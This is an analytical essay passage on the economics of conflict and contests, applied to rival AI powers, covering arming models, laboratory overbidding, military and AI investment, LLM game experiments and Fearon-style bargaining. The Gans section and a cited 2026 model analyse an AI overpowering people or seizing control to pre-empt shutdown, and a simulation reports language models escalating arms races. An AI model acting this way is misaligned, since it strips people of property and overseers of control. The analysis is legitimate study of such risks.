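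Suppose two parties spend the same fraction of their holdings on fighting in every round, and each contest redivides all the resources between them. Whether an initial advantage grows or shrinks then depends on how decisive the contest is. Each round raises the ratio between their holdings to the power r, where r measures decisiveness. If one party starts with 10 percent more than the other and r = 0.5, the ratio falls from 1.1 to 1.05 and then to 1.02, so the parties move back towards equality. If r = 2, the ratio rises to 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.6 and, after five rounds, 21.

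The income condition limits how many parties can survive. In the equal-party model, each ends up with R/(1 + r(N − 1)) units of butter. If each has 100 units of resources and needs 15 units of butter to survive, and r = 1, six parties can survive but seven can't. When anarchy breaks down, it may give way to a hierarchy, or to what Hirshleifer called "amorphy", where nobody holds resources long enough to defend them. Fish in the open sea live like this, eating what they find and guarding no territory.

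Hirshleifer's conditions complicate the case for expecting great waste in a multipolar world. A high r makes rivals arm heavily, but also makes them less likely to remain rivals for long. A takeover doesn't necessarily end the waste either. Skaperdas (2011) argues that rulers who each own a territory emerge from anarchy and provide security using fewer resources than individuals would need, but then use up all the resources this frees by fighting one another for power.

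### What AI would change

AI could greatly reduce the resources needed to produce both goods and weapons, but in the basic model neither change affects the share of resources that goes into arming. If every party's productivity triples, the pool is three times as large, but making each gun means giving up three times as much butter. If guns take half the resources to make for everybody, each party makes twice as many and their relative strength stays the same. The share changes only if AI alters something else, such as the decisiveness of fighting, the contestable share or the gap between rivals.

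Labour that can be copied is harder to assess because AI workers still need land, energy and materials. Skaperdas and Vaidya use a model with two groups that contest part of a country's land. Land produces oil, and labour produces either butter or guns. Let α be the fraction of their income that people spend on oil, and let σ be the fraction of land that is secure. If the country doesn't trade with the rest of the world, their equations put the share of labour that goes into guns at

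α(1 − σ)/(2(1 − α) + α(1 − σ))

The amount of labour doesn't appear in this formula, so copying every worker doubles both butter and guns and leaves the share of labour making guns unchanged. With half the land insecure and half of income going on oil, that share is 20 percent. But copying labour could also make land and energy the main bottleneck, which would raise their share of total spending, α. If α rose from a half to four-fifths, 50 percent of labour would make guns. The share making guns would fall if AI found good substitutes for the scarce resource.

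There is some evidence that valuable natural resources attract violence. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite work by Dube and Vargas on Colombia, where a 137 percent rise in oil prices between 1998 and 2005 led to an additional 14 percent increase in paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality. Dal Bó and Dal Bó offer an explanation that would also apply to AI. If seizing things takes mostly labour, a boom in industries that use little labour makes theft more attractive relative to work. But robots that fight and robots that build may cost the same to copy, in which case AI wouldn't favour either activity by making labour cheap.

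Trade, which the basic model leaves out, can increase or reduce arming. In the example with half the land insecure and α at a half, a unit of oil exchanges for 0.8 units of butter before the country opens to trade. If the world price is 1, the country exports oil, the contested land becomes more valuable, and the share of labour that goes into guns rises from 20 to 25 percent. The output lost to the extra guns exceeds the gain from trade, so the country's people end up about 2 percent worse off. A country that imports oil benefits from both cheaper oil and less fighting over its own land. By the same logic, a world market in computing power would reduce arming where it made local chips less valuable and increase it where it made them more valuable.

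If faster growth reaches only some of the rivals, those left behind would give up relatively less by making guns, as in the example with a fourfold difference in productivity. Skaperdas's 2005 chapter reports Gonzalez's finding that a country may refuse a better technology even when it is free, because adopting it would put the country at a disadvantage against its rivals. The basic model can't show how growth affects timing, since each party chooses only once. Growth makes both early conquests and early investment in production more valuable, because both compound.

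Cheap weapons could increase arming if they helped attackers more than defenders or let many more parties take part. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if AI improves cyberattack more than defence, coercion could become easier and more widespread. The report also describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models ran eight simulated nations. Arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions, and all five models tested escalated at least some of the time, although peaceful options were available. These were off-the-shelf models from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how current systems would behave. But the experiment suggests that some AI decision-makers could arm for reasons unrelated to the costs and benefits in the model of producing and taking.

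AI may also let a conqueror produce without the cooperation of a rival's workers. An invader can take a country's factories, but the engineers may flee or refuse to work. Suppose half of what two rivals produce depends on people who would never work for a conqueror. Then only the other half is contestable, and at r = 1 the rivals spend 25 percent of their resources on guns. If AI systems that would work for any owner replaced those people, everything would be contestable and spending on guns would rise to 50 percent. This could be AI's largest effect on arming, but owners might avoid it by building hardware that stops working if seized.

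### Gans's jungle

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, asks whether a single AI would choose to acquire power. The AI's only goal is to make paperclips, Nick Bostrom's example of how a harmless-sounding goal could lead a very capable AI to take everything. Gans places it in a "jungle", an economic model by Piccione and Rubinstein in which the stronger party can take everything from anyone weaker. People range in strength from 0 to 1. The AI starts with no strength but can buy it, and then takes the resources of everyone weaker than it is.

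The AI adds strength as long as the next person's resources exceed the extra resources needed to overpower them. Suppose that people of every strength from 0 to 1 hold equal amounts, 100 units in total, and that reaching strength s uses 30s² units. Even close to strength 1, adding strength uses only about 60 units per unit of strength and gains 100, so the AI overpowers everyone. It uses 30 units, takes 100 and has 70 left for paperclips. If reaching strength s uses 80s² units instead, the AI stops at 0.625 and the strongest 37.5 percent of people keep what they own. By the first section's measure, the first case wastes 30 percent of resources and transfers the rest, although the people lose everything.

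Gans then argues that such an AI might not seek power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. Such a specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would keep all the resources for itself. The paperclip AI would foresee this and never switch the specialist on, for the same reason that people worry about switching on a powerful AI. It could still safely use research AIs, which have no power to take anything, and would get its resources through voluntary trade.

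Gans considers two ways this restraint could fail. First, a superintelligent AI might be better than people at specifying goals, and so could build a specialist that hands over what it seizes. Gans doubts this would work, because a specialist that is never certain it has finished would keep gathering power. Second, an AI might improve itself directly while keeping its original goal. Gans accepts that the restraint would then disappear, but leaves open whether such an AI is possible. Self-copying would pose a similar problem, since a copy that also wanted only paperclips would have no reason to rob the original.

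Rivalry is a further problem for the argument. Gans's model has only one AI, so restraint never leaves it exposed to another AI whose makers have solved the control problem. The people in the model can't arm, form alliances or call on the law, and once the AI is strong enough, it loses nothing by taking their property. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models choices on both sides. The AI chooses between staying peaceful and seizing control, and human authorities choose between trusting it and trying to shut it down first. If the AI does at least as well by seizing control as by staying peaceful, the only equilibrium is conflict. An AI that expects an attack also has more reason to strike, so people who prepare to shut it down could cause the confrontation they fear.

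## What people, states and companies have spent on contests

The formulas in the last two sections assume that competitors make no mistakes and care only about their average return. In practice, people in laboratory experiments usually spend more than the fixed-prize formula implies, while states put a far smaller share of their output into arms than the simplest model of producing and taking implies.

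### Contests in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely see how much effort a contestant makes outside a laboratory, so most tests of the theory are experiments. Millner and Pratt ran the first experiment on Tullock's raffle in 1989. They put people in pairs, changed the pairs every round and offered a prize of $8. In theory, identical players should each have spent $2. On average they spent significantly more, and the amounts varied widely from person to person.

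Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies of this kind. Twenty-eight found statistically significant overspending, ranging from 10 to 256 percent above the prediction, and the median was 72 percent. In a two-person raffle, 72 percent overspending would raise the dissipation rate D from 50 percent to 86 percent. Participants in several studies lost money on average.

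The median mixes contests of different sizes, and size matters a great deal. From a regression across the studies, Sheremeta expects overspending of only about 22 percent when two people compete and each has a budget equal to the prize. That gives a D of 61 percent. Lim, Matros and Turocy varied the number of players within one experiment, and their overspending rates imply these values of D:

| Players | Predicted D | Overspending | Observed D |
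|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

In an experiment, nine people competing for a prize together spent almost three times its value. They could do this because the experimenter had given them money to spend. Companies or states could keep overspending like this only while they had reserves or willing backers.

The size of the budget affects spending even when the budget is larger than the amount theory predicts people will spend. In one of Sheremeta's own experiments, four people competed for a prize of 120, and theory predicted that each would spend 22.5. With a budget of 60 they spent 29.3 on average, which made D 98 percent, and with a budget of 40 they spent 21.0, which made D 70 percent. The two studies in the review that found no significant overspending had both set tight limits on what people could spend.

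Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalysed the same 30 studies. Each extra contestant raised the overspending rate by about 20 percentage points. Larger budgets also raised it, up to about 1.4 times the prize, and then lowered it. People who played just once overspent by about 45 percentage points more than people who played repeatedly against changing opponents, probably because they had no chance to learn. This is a bad sign for AI rivals who expect a single decisive contest. But all 30 experiments took place in five Western countries, and Chowdhury and Marini caution that their pooling falls short of good meta-analysis practice because they could not give more weight to the more precise studies.

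People don't overspend in every kind of contest, either. Their effort in tournaments that award prizes by rank is usually close to the prediction, and some experiments with two-player all-pay auctions have found no excess. The laboratory evidence therefore supports correcting the raffle formula slightly for two rivals and substantially for many, but not multiplying every estimate by 1.72.

### Why people overspend

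One explanation is confusion. Somebody who doesn't understand the game may pick any amount between zero and the whole budget, so a bigger budget leaves more room to err on the high side, which would explain the budget's effect. Models of noisy choice also predict that overspending grows with the number of players. Mistakes also cost little. If four people compete for 100 and three of them spend the predicted 18.75, the fourth can spend twice that and still expect to gain 2.5, compared with 6.25 for the best choice. A player who sees only wins and losses would need many rounds to notice the difference.

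Mistaken fear of the rival is a poor explanation for overspending, at least in two-person raffles. If the rival spends 25 on a prize of 100, the best reply is also 25. If the rival spends 49, the best reply is only 21, because each extra ticket adds less to the chance of winning when there are already so many. The best reply to 9 is also 21. So a person who misjudges the rival in either direction should spend less than the theory predicts.

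Some people like winning for its own sake. After 30 rounds with a prize of 120, Sheremeta asked participants to bid once more for a prize of zero. More than 40 percent still paid something, and those who paid more had also tended to spend more on the real prize. Ignoring this pleasure in winning overstates the waste. If two rivals compete for a prize of 100 and each values the pleasure of winning at another 72, they will together spend 86, and an observer who knows only about the money will put D at 86 percent. By the rivals' own values the prize was worth 172, so D was 50 percent.

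Spite and concern for status have a similar effect on spending. Suppose each of two rivals counts a unit lost by the other as worth s units to itself. Losing the prize to the rival now hurts twice, so each behaves as if the prize were (1 + s) times as large, and together they spend

D = (1 + s)/2

The contest is an ordinary raffle when s = 0. At s = 1, each contestant cares only about the gap between them, and together they spend the full value of the prize. Sheremeta describes an experiment by Mago and colleagues in which 67 percent of participants behaved as if they wanted to be ahead of the others as well as to earn money. An AI power that regards its rival's goals as actively bad would have a similar reason to spend more.

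Overconfidence can also push spending above the value of the prize. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) models players who overestimate how much their effort matters. Moderate overconfidence raises everyone's effort and draws in more entrants. When overconfidence is already high relative to the number of players, more of it reduces effort, presumably because each player thinks a little effort will be enough.

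Several of these causes might weaken outside the laboratory. Spending falls as people gain experience, though it stays above the prediction. Pairs who decided together spent 25 percent less than individuals, and governments and companies usually decide in groups. People also spend less when they have earned their budget, and they spend closer to the prediction when effort wins a share of the prize instead of a chance at all of it. Cason and colleagues found that rivals who could talk to each other often agreed to spend almost nothing.

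### Import licences

Krueger's 1974 estimates are the best-known attempt to measure contest spending in a whole economy. Krueger estimated that the privileges created by the Indian government's controls on imports, credit and several commodities were worth 7.3 percent of national income in 1964. Most of that value came from import licences. For Turkey, Krueger compared what a sample of imports cost on arrival with what they sold for. The gap implied that import licences were worth about 15 percent of national output in 1968.

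Both figures measure the prize, V. They equal the waste only if D is 1, an assumption that Tullock later doubted. If two equal firms had competed for each Turkish licence in a raffle, together they would have spent about 7.5 percent of output, and ten firms would have spent 13.5 percent. Where officials took bribes, part of that spending was a transfer rather than waste. However, the laboratory results suggest that many inexperienced applicants could together have spent more than the licences were worth.

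Direct records of political spending point to much lower figures. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues asked in 2003 why there was so little money in American politics. Candidates, parties and other groups had spent roughly $3 billion on national campaigns in 2000, while the federal government was spending about $2 trillion a year. The comparison leaves out lobbying, and campaign money cannot redirect most of the budget. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that people spend as much on political favours as the favours are worth. Either the contestable share of a budget is small or D is far below 1, and these totals are not enough to determine which.

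### Armies and wars

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put world military spending in 2024 at $2.7 trillion, or 2.5 percent of world output. In the simplest arming model, two equal parties each spend 50 percent of what they have on arms. The model matches the 2.5 percent figure if only 5 percent of what each party has is contestable. If everything were contestable and only an advantage to defence held spending down, a gun would have to count 77 times as much in defence as in attack to produce the same figure.

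The model fits some countries better than the world average suggests. Ukraine spent 34 percent of its output on its armed forces in 2024 because an invader was contesting its territory and its existence as a state. Most countries spend little because, for several reasons, nobody can currently take much from them.

Most governments accept most existing borders, so a state doesn't need enough force to win each province again every year. This custom covers land much better than computer networks, orbits or the seabed, and AI systems that hold power without territory might have no equivalent. Without one, they would need some other way to agree on who owns what, or more of their resources would be open to dispute.

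Deterrence also saves money, because a state that could still destroy its enemy's cities after losing a war doesn't need an army as large as the enemy's. But it does so by making a possible war far more destructive, so a small military budget is no evidence that the expected loss from fighting is small. The saving also depends on the weapons surviving a first attack. If AI made it possible to find hidden submarines or disable command systems, states might have to buy many more weapons to be sure that some would survive.

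Trade gives a country something to lose from attacking its customers and suppliers. An AI power that could run its own mines, factories and laboratories would have less to lose. Conquerors also have trouble making a hostile population productive, which helps protect countries from attack. As the last section explained, that protection would shrink if AI systems did the work and served whoever controlled the hardware. Of the four reasons, this one looks least likely to hold between AI powers, unless owners can disable their hardware before losing it.

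Fighting also reduces economic output. Ukraine's output fell by about 29 percent in 2022, the first year of the full-scale invasion. Longer, less intense conflicts reduce output more gradually. Paul Collier estimated in 1999 that civil war lowers a country's growth by about 2.2 percentage points a year, which leaves income about 14 percent lower after seven years than it would otherwise have been. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal compared the Basque Country with a weighted combination of other Spanish regions that had resembled it before the terrorist campaign began. They concluded that terrorism had reduced the region's output per person by about 10 percent.

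These numbers are only rough guides to d, the share of remaining resources that fighting destroys. Output includes shells as well as tractors, so a country can shift from making tractors to making shells with no fall in output. A year's output also reflects deaths and most ruined buildings only through the production lost that year. And all these wars left most of the world's economy intact, so we can't infer from them how much a war between powers able to strike everywhere would destroy.

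### AI investment as contest spending

The companies building AI now spend on the scale of large armies. Amazon reported about $131 billion of capital spending for 2025, Alphabet $91 billion and Meta $72 billion. Early in 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Those forecasts total roughly $500 billion, most of it for data centres and the chips inside them, though Amazon's figure also includes warehouses.

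Some of this spending is clearly a response to rivals. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was much greater than the risk of investing too much. A company might believe this because it fears losing its market to a competitor or because it expects many customers. The sums alone don't show whether the motive was fear or expected demand, so it would be a mistake to count all the money as waste.

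The right comparison is with what the same companies would have spent if they had coordinated. Call actual investment I and coordinated investment I₀. From the difference, subtract T, the part that only moves money to suppliers, and U, the useful value that the extra equipment provides:

waste = I − I₀ − T − U

Suppose that rivals invest 500 but would have invested only 350 if they had cooperated. Of the extra 150, suppliers keep 60 as additional profit because the rush has raised prices, and the extra machines do work worth 30. The remaining 60 is waste, or 12 percent of the total investment. These numbers are invented, but suppliers' additional profit could well be large, since Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, has kept more than half its revenue as net profit in recent years.

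Buying early can waste money even when every machine is used. If a chip costs $100 today and an equally good one will cost $70 next year, a company that buys now pays $30 extra to have it a year sooner. If customers would pay at least $30 for that year's computing, nothing is lost. But if the company buys early only to keep a rival from getting ahead, and the rival does the same, both have paid for a lead that neither gets. Teams that separately train similar models at great expense, without sharing what they learn, also duplicate work that a joint project would do once.

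I₀, the amount companies would invest if they coordinated, is the hardest number in the formula to find because nobody can observe that world. Real coordination might also be worse for everyone else. A cartel of AI companies could build too few data centres and charge high prices, in which case some of the extra investment under competition would provide a benefit that the cartel had withheld. I₀ should therefore be the amount companies would invest if they coordinated to avoid duplication but still served all the customers worth serving.

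Even if the whole $500 billion were wasted, it would be less than half a percent of world output, so today's investment race contributes little to a, the part of the loss that comes from spending. Investment figures don't measure how the race might affect the chance of a disaster.

### AI agents in contests

It is still mostly unknown whether AI systems would overspend as people do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, May 2026) reviews 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. The studies cover bargaining, cooperation, coordination and ordinary auctions, but not Tullock contests or all-pay auctions.

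Teo's review also predicts that language models will waste less than people in well-known games, because they have read the textbook solutions and can recall the rational answer without the difficulties that cause people to err. N copies of a model in a raffle should spend close to (N − 1)/N of the prize, so a nine-way contest would waste 89 percent of it instead of the 293 percent that Lim and colleagues observed. The prediction is weaker for unfamiliar games, and a real struggle between AI powers would not resemble a textbook game.

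Evidence from related games is mixed. In an auction where the item is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much, the highest bidder has often overestimated its value the most, and so pays too much. According to Teo's review, Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4 made this mistake, as people do, although its bids were closer than people's to what theory predicts for bidders who dislike risk. But GPT-4 is far behind current models, and the losers in such an auction pay nothing.

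*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including an all-pay auction. It combines the auction results with those of three other competitive games into one index, which doesn't show how much the models spent, and it has no human comparison for the auction. The models scored similarly on that index, but how often they cooperated ranged from 1.5 percent of the time for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Keeping bids low in a repeated contest is a form of cooperation, so two equally skilled models could still waste very different amounts.

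*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models divide a fixed budget. Each player spread 100 campaign trips over nine states, won each state where it sent more trips than its opponent, and needed a majority of the states. More than 200 people entered, and they took all of the top ten places even when language models had as many entries as humans. The strategy that won the first two tournaments put 85 trips into five states, while the models tended to follow simpler patterns. This is some evidence that models don't play every well-known game as theory recommends. Unspent trips had no value, so the tournaments couldn't show whether models would overspend. The results are also limited to entries from the autumn of 2025.

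A June follow-up, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), tested models in a game where players choose how much to put into a common pot. People contribute less as the rounds go by, but the models kept their contributions level or increased them. A model that was equally slow to adjust in a contest would, unlike people, not cut its spending with experience. The study used small models from the Qwen 2.5 family, which are far behind current ones.

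The closest thing to a direct test is *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, September 2026), in which 1,395 people played a live all-pay auction for a prize of 100 points, either with each other or with one of two AI agents. The agents were small purpose-built networks, not language models. One imitated human bidding, and the other favoured the choices that had worked best for people. Players raised their bids in steps of 5, and both paid their final bid. A player who has bid 95 against 100 loses 95 by stopping but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning, so the bids can climb past the value of the prize. In 14 percent of pairs, the winning bid averaged more than 100 over the 30 rounds.

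The median winning bid was about 9 points lower against either agent than between two people. This figure leaves out what the loser also pays, but the drop suggests less escalation. Yet both players finished with a profit in only 5 percent of the pairs that included an agent, compared with 15 percent of the human pairs. Some people had settled into taking turns winning with low bids, which the agents seldom did. Ferraz and Houf attribute this to the training data, which came from 206 human pairs. Both players had finished with a profit in only 28 of them.

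Bids also depended on what people believed their opponent might be. When the actual opponent was the same, telling people that it was or might be human raised the median winning bid by 6.7 points, and telling them that it might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered the bid by 8.8 points. The difference came mainly from how often people raised their own bid when they were already ahead. Labeling the opponent only as "an AI" had no detectable effect.

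## When rivals settle and when they fight

Rivals who have already paid for their weapons still have to decide whether to use them. In most of the models so far this decision made no difference, because half the prize was worth as much to a competitor as an even chance of all of it. But real fighting kills people and wrecks what the two sides are fighting over. They could avoid these losses by agreeing in advance to the division they expect war to produce on average. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, called their failure to do so the central puzzle about war. A solution has to explain why the two sides miss a deal that both would prefer, not just show that each has something to gain by fighting.

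### The bargaining range

Let the prize be worth 1. If A and B fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs A c1 and B c2 in the same units. A's average return from war is p − c1, so A prefers any share x larger than that. B's average return is 1 − p − c2, and B gets 1 − x from a deal, so B prefers the deal as long as x is smaller than p + c2. Both sides therefore prefer every division in this range to war:

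p − c1 < x < p + c2

The width of the bargaining range equals the total cost of the war, c1 + c2. In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for it with even chances. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both gain from any split that gives each more than $30.

Rivals have reasons to settle besides avoiding destruction. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, points out that most people dislike risk, and that a winner who takes all the land may have too little labour to farm it. Suppose a rival's satisfaction grows with the square root of what it owns. An even chance of winning 100 units or nothing is then worth the same to it as a certain 25, so two such rivals would accept any split between 25 and 75 even if war destroyed nothing. AI systems may not share this dislike of risk. One that wants as many paperclips as possible values the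 last ton of steel as much as the first, and would take a fair gamble on losing everything.

Fearon argued that several familiar explanations of war don't show why states fight instead of making a deal that would spare both sides the damage. The lack of a world government, for example, means that nothing stops states from fighting, but it doesn't explain why they would pass up such a deal. Fearon found two explanations convincing for why rational leaders fight. The sides may have private information that they have reason to misreport, or they may face a commitment problem, meaning that a party can't bind itself to keep the bargain later.

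### Hidden costs and hidden strength

Suppose the odds are even and war would cost A 0.1. A doesn't know what war would cost B. It could be 0.05 or 0.3, with equal probability. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A hardy B expects 0.45 from fighting and a vulnerable B expects 0.2, so A has two sensible offers:

| A offers B | If war costs B 0.05 | If war costs B 0.3 | A's average |
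|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Peace, A keeps 0.55 | Peace, A keeps 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | War, A gets 0.40 | Peace, A keeps 0.80 | 0.60 |

A does better with the low offer, although it leads to war half the time. Each war destroys 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 of the prize, so the average loss is 7.5 percent of the prize. If the prize is a tenth of everything the two sides own, that is only 0.75 percent of the total.

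The average loss can fall when A would lose more in a war. As A's own loss from war rises from 0.1 towards 0.2, A keeps making the low offer and the average loss rises to 12.5 percent. Above 0.2, A prefers the safe offer and the average loss drops to zero. A also makes the safe offer if it thinks B has less than a 37.5 percent chance of being vulnerable.

B can't solve the problem by telling A how much war would hurt B. If A made a better offer to any B that said war would hurt it little, every B would say so. Fearon showed that announcements that a state loses nothing by making leave the risk of war in this kind of model unchanged, and he saw the same difficulty in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already written on 18 July that there was "certain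 to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A warning is believable only if a less determined state wouldn't risk giving it. Mobilising an army is one such warning, but steps like this can themselves lead to war.

States may also disagree about who would win. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance. Those probabilities add up to nearly 1.5, and any excess over 1 narrows the bargaining range by that share of the prize's value. A deal was therefore possible only if the two sides expected their combined losses from war to equal at least about half the value of the prize. Japan had better intelligence about Russia than Russia had about Japan. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have weakened its attack by revealing its plans. An AI power with a secret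 cyberattack method would face the same problem, since a rival that learned the details could fix the flaw that the attack exploits.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that private information explains long wars, because a few years of fighting teach each side what the other can do. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell also thinks private information is an odd explanation for the 1930s, when Britain made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain.

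*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions for war are necessary but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war happened is like explaining why a coin came up heads. This is a serious problem for historians but a smaller one here, because estimating the average loss requires only the probability of war and the damage it would do.

### Deals that one side would later break

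Suppose the prize yields an income of 1 every year. A would win a war this year with probability p, but from next year on it will be stronger and would win with probability p + Δ. War destroys a share f of the income for good. (The first section's d is an average that includes the cases where no war happens, while f is the damage if one does.)

If B attacks now, it gets (1 − p)(1 − f) a year on average. If it waits, A will be able to insist on at least what it could then get by fighting, which is (p + Δ)(1 − f), and B can keep only the rest. When both sides are patient enough that a single year hardly matters, B does better to attack if

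(1 − p)(1 − f) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − f)

which simplifies to Powell's condition:

Δ(1 − f) > f

For example, suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 30 to 70 percent next year, and war would destroy 20 percent of the value at stake. B gets 0.56 a year by attacking now and at most 0.44 by waiting. A would get only 0.24 from the war, so both would prefer a permanent deal that gave A 0.34 and B 0.66. But next year A will be able to get 0.56 by threatening to fight, and it can't commit now to taking only 0.34. B therefore attacks, even though neither side is hiding anything and they agree about the odds. As Fearon stresses, B fears the peace terms it will have to accept once A is stronger, even if A would never attack.

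The more damage war does, the larger the shift needed to cause it. If war destroys 10 percent of the income, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. At 20 percent it takes 25 points, and at 40 percent it takes 67. If war destroys half the income or more, no shift is large enough.

A power that rises slowly has more time to pay its rival not to attack. Suppose A's rise from 30 to 70 percent is gradual and both sides discount future income at 5 percent a year. Letting B have all the income until the shift was complete could be enough to keep B from attacking if the shift took about five years or more, but not if it took one or two. Fast AI progress could therefore cause a war that slower progress to the same point would not. If better AI systems turned the weaker state into the likely winner of a war within a few months, that state would have almost no time to pay its rival enough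 to prevent an attack.

However, a lead in AI does not necessarily give a state a better chance of winning a war. A rival that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would keep f high whatever the odds of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would fight a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attacker may be unable to eliminate a rival's AI programme, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. The first reason will weaken as AI systems improve, and the third depends on what the systems are visibly doing.

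A rising power can also try to reassure its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could promise not to trample its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It would be hard to convince adversaries who were already sure of the worst. The promise would work better on uncertain ones, because it would only need to keep their fear below the level at which they would attack. In the example above, if B thinks there is an even chance that A will never use its new strength, B expects an average shift of 20 points instead of 40. That is below the 25 points at which B would attack, so a promise that B only half believes would be enough to prevent war.

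An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two sides are fighting over a prize worth 1, whichever attacks first wins 70 percent of the time, and each loses 0.15 by fighting. Either side then expects 0.55 from a surprise attack and will keep the peace only if it gets at least that much. Together they need 1.1, which is more than there is to divide. Powell treats this as another shift in power, since a side that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 had strong views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. More plausibly, the advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would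 accept, which makes every other obstacle to a settlement harder to overcome.

Sometimes the concession itself shifts power, as when the prize is high ground. Powell describes a later model in which Fearon found, surprisingly, that rivals can still avoid war if each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. The weaker side then gives up ground a little at a time. Peace is harder to keep when one small piece of ground, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. An AI model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are more like the pass, because half a set is of little use and a rival that has copied the full set can't give it back in a way others could trust.

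A state or company can also fight because its leader gains from a war that hurts everyone else. Suppose A's leader controls everything A owns while in office and gets nothing afterwards. Each side is equally likely to win a war, which would destroy 20 percent of the prize. The best deal B would accept gives A 0.6 of the prize. If the leader has only an even chance of staying in office after a settlement, the deal is worth 0.3 to the leader. If victory would raise that chance to 90 percent, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The leader therefore fights, although A as a whole gets an average of 0.4 from war and would get 0.6 from the deal. Powell traces this to a commitment problem inside the country, because the leader's domestic rivals can't promise to share the gains from peace after they take office.

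### Prizes that nobody can split

Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide between rivals. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war between rational states, but thought this rare because states can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid fighting over it. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts.

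Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose two sides have even chances in a war over an indivisible prize worth 1, and the war would destroy 20 percent of the prize. War is then worth 0.4 to each side, while tossing a coin for the prize is worth 0.5, so both prefer the toss. But the loser of the toss gets nothing and could still get 0.4 on average by fighting, so it has reason to ignore the result. The two sides have no way to make the loser accept the toss.

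Something similar can happen when the whole is worth more than its parts. Skaperdas suggests that this, more than true indivisibility, explains why a plain or valley did better under one state, which could build a single irrigation and transport system. If each half of a prize is worth only 0.3, two sides that each expect 0.4 from war will not agree to halve it. One could buy the other out with a share of the income from the undivided whole, but the buyer may stop paying once it controls everything.

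AI powers could face this problem over a computing network that works much better as one system. They might find sharing easier than old monarchies did, since computers can switch between owners' tasks every few seconds. But sharing the network's use wouldn't settle who held the master controls.

### How a long future can favour war

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, show that a longer future can make rivals more likely to fight. A side that gains an advantage today may use it to do better tomorrow, so the rewards of victory compound. Peace means sharing today's income and giving up the chance of a permanent advantage. A longer future is also often thought to help rivals cooperate, because each has more to lose if the other retaliates later.

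Skaperdas's 2006 model shows how this works. Two equal rivals dispute a resource that yields 1 in every period. If they fight, the winner keeps the resource forever and never has to arm again, but war permanently destroys a share f of what it yields. If they settle, nothing is destroyed, but both have to arm again in every period to keep their bargaining positions. Let δ be the present value of one unit of income in the next period, so a higher δ means more patience. The rivals fight if

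(1 − f)/f > 2(1 − δ)/δ

At δ = 0.25, the rivals fight if war would destroy less than 14 percent of the yield. That threshold rises to 33 percent at δ = 0.5 and 60 percent at δ = 0.75. More patient rivals, those with a higher δ, accept a more destructive war because they weigh it against a longer period of armed peace.

The most extreme results are hard to believe. At δ = 0.75 and f = 0.2, each rival would spend 0.8 on arms in every period of peace, so together they would spend more than the resource yields. This is possible in the model because there is no limit on what they can borrow or draw from elsewhere. The model also assumes that they must buy all their arms again each period, although real weapons last for years. Victory is also less final than the model assumes, especially with several powers, since whoever defeats one rival must still arm against the rest.

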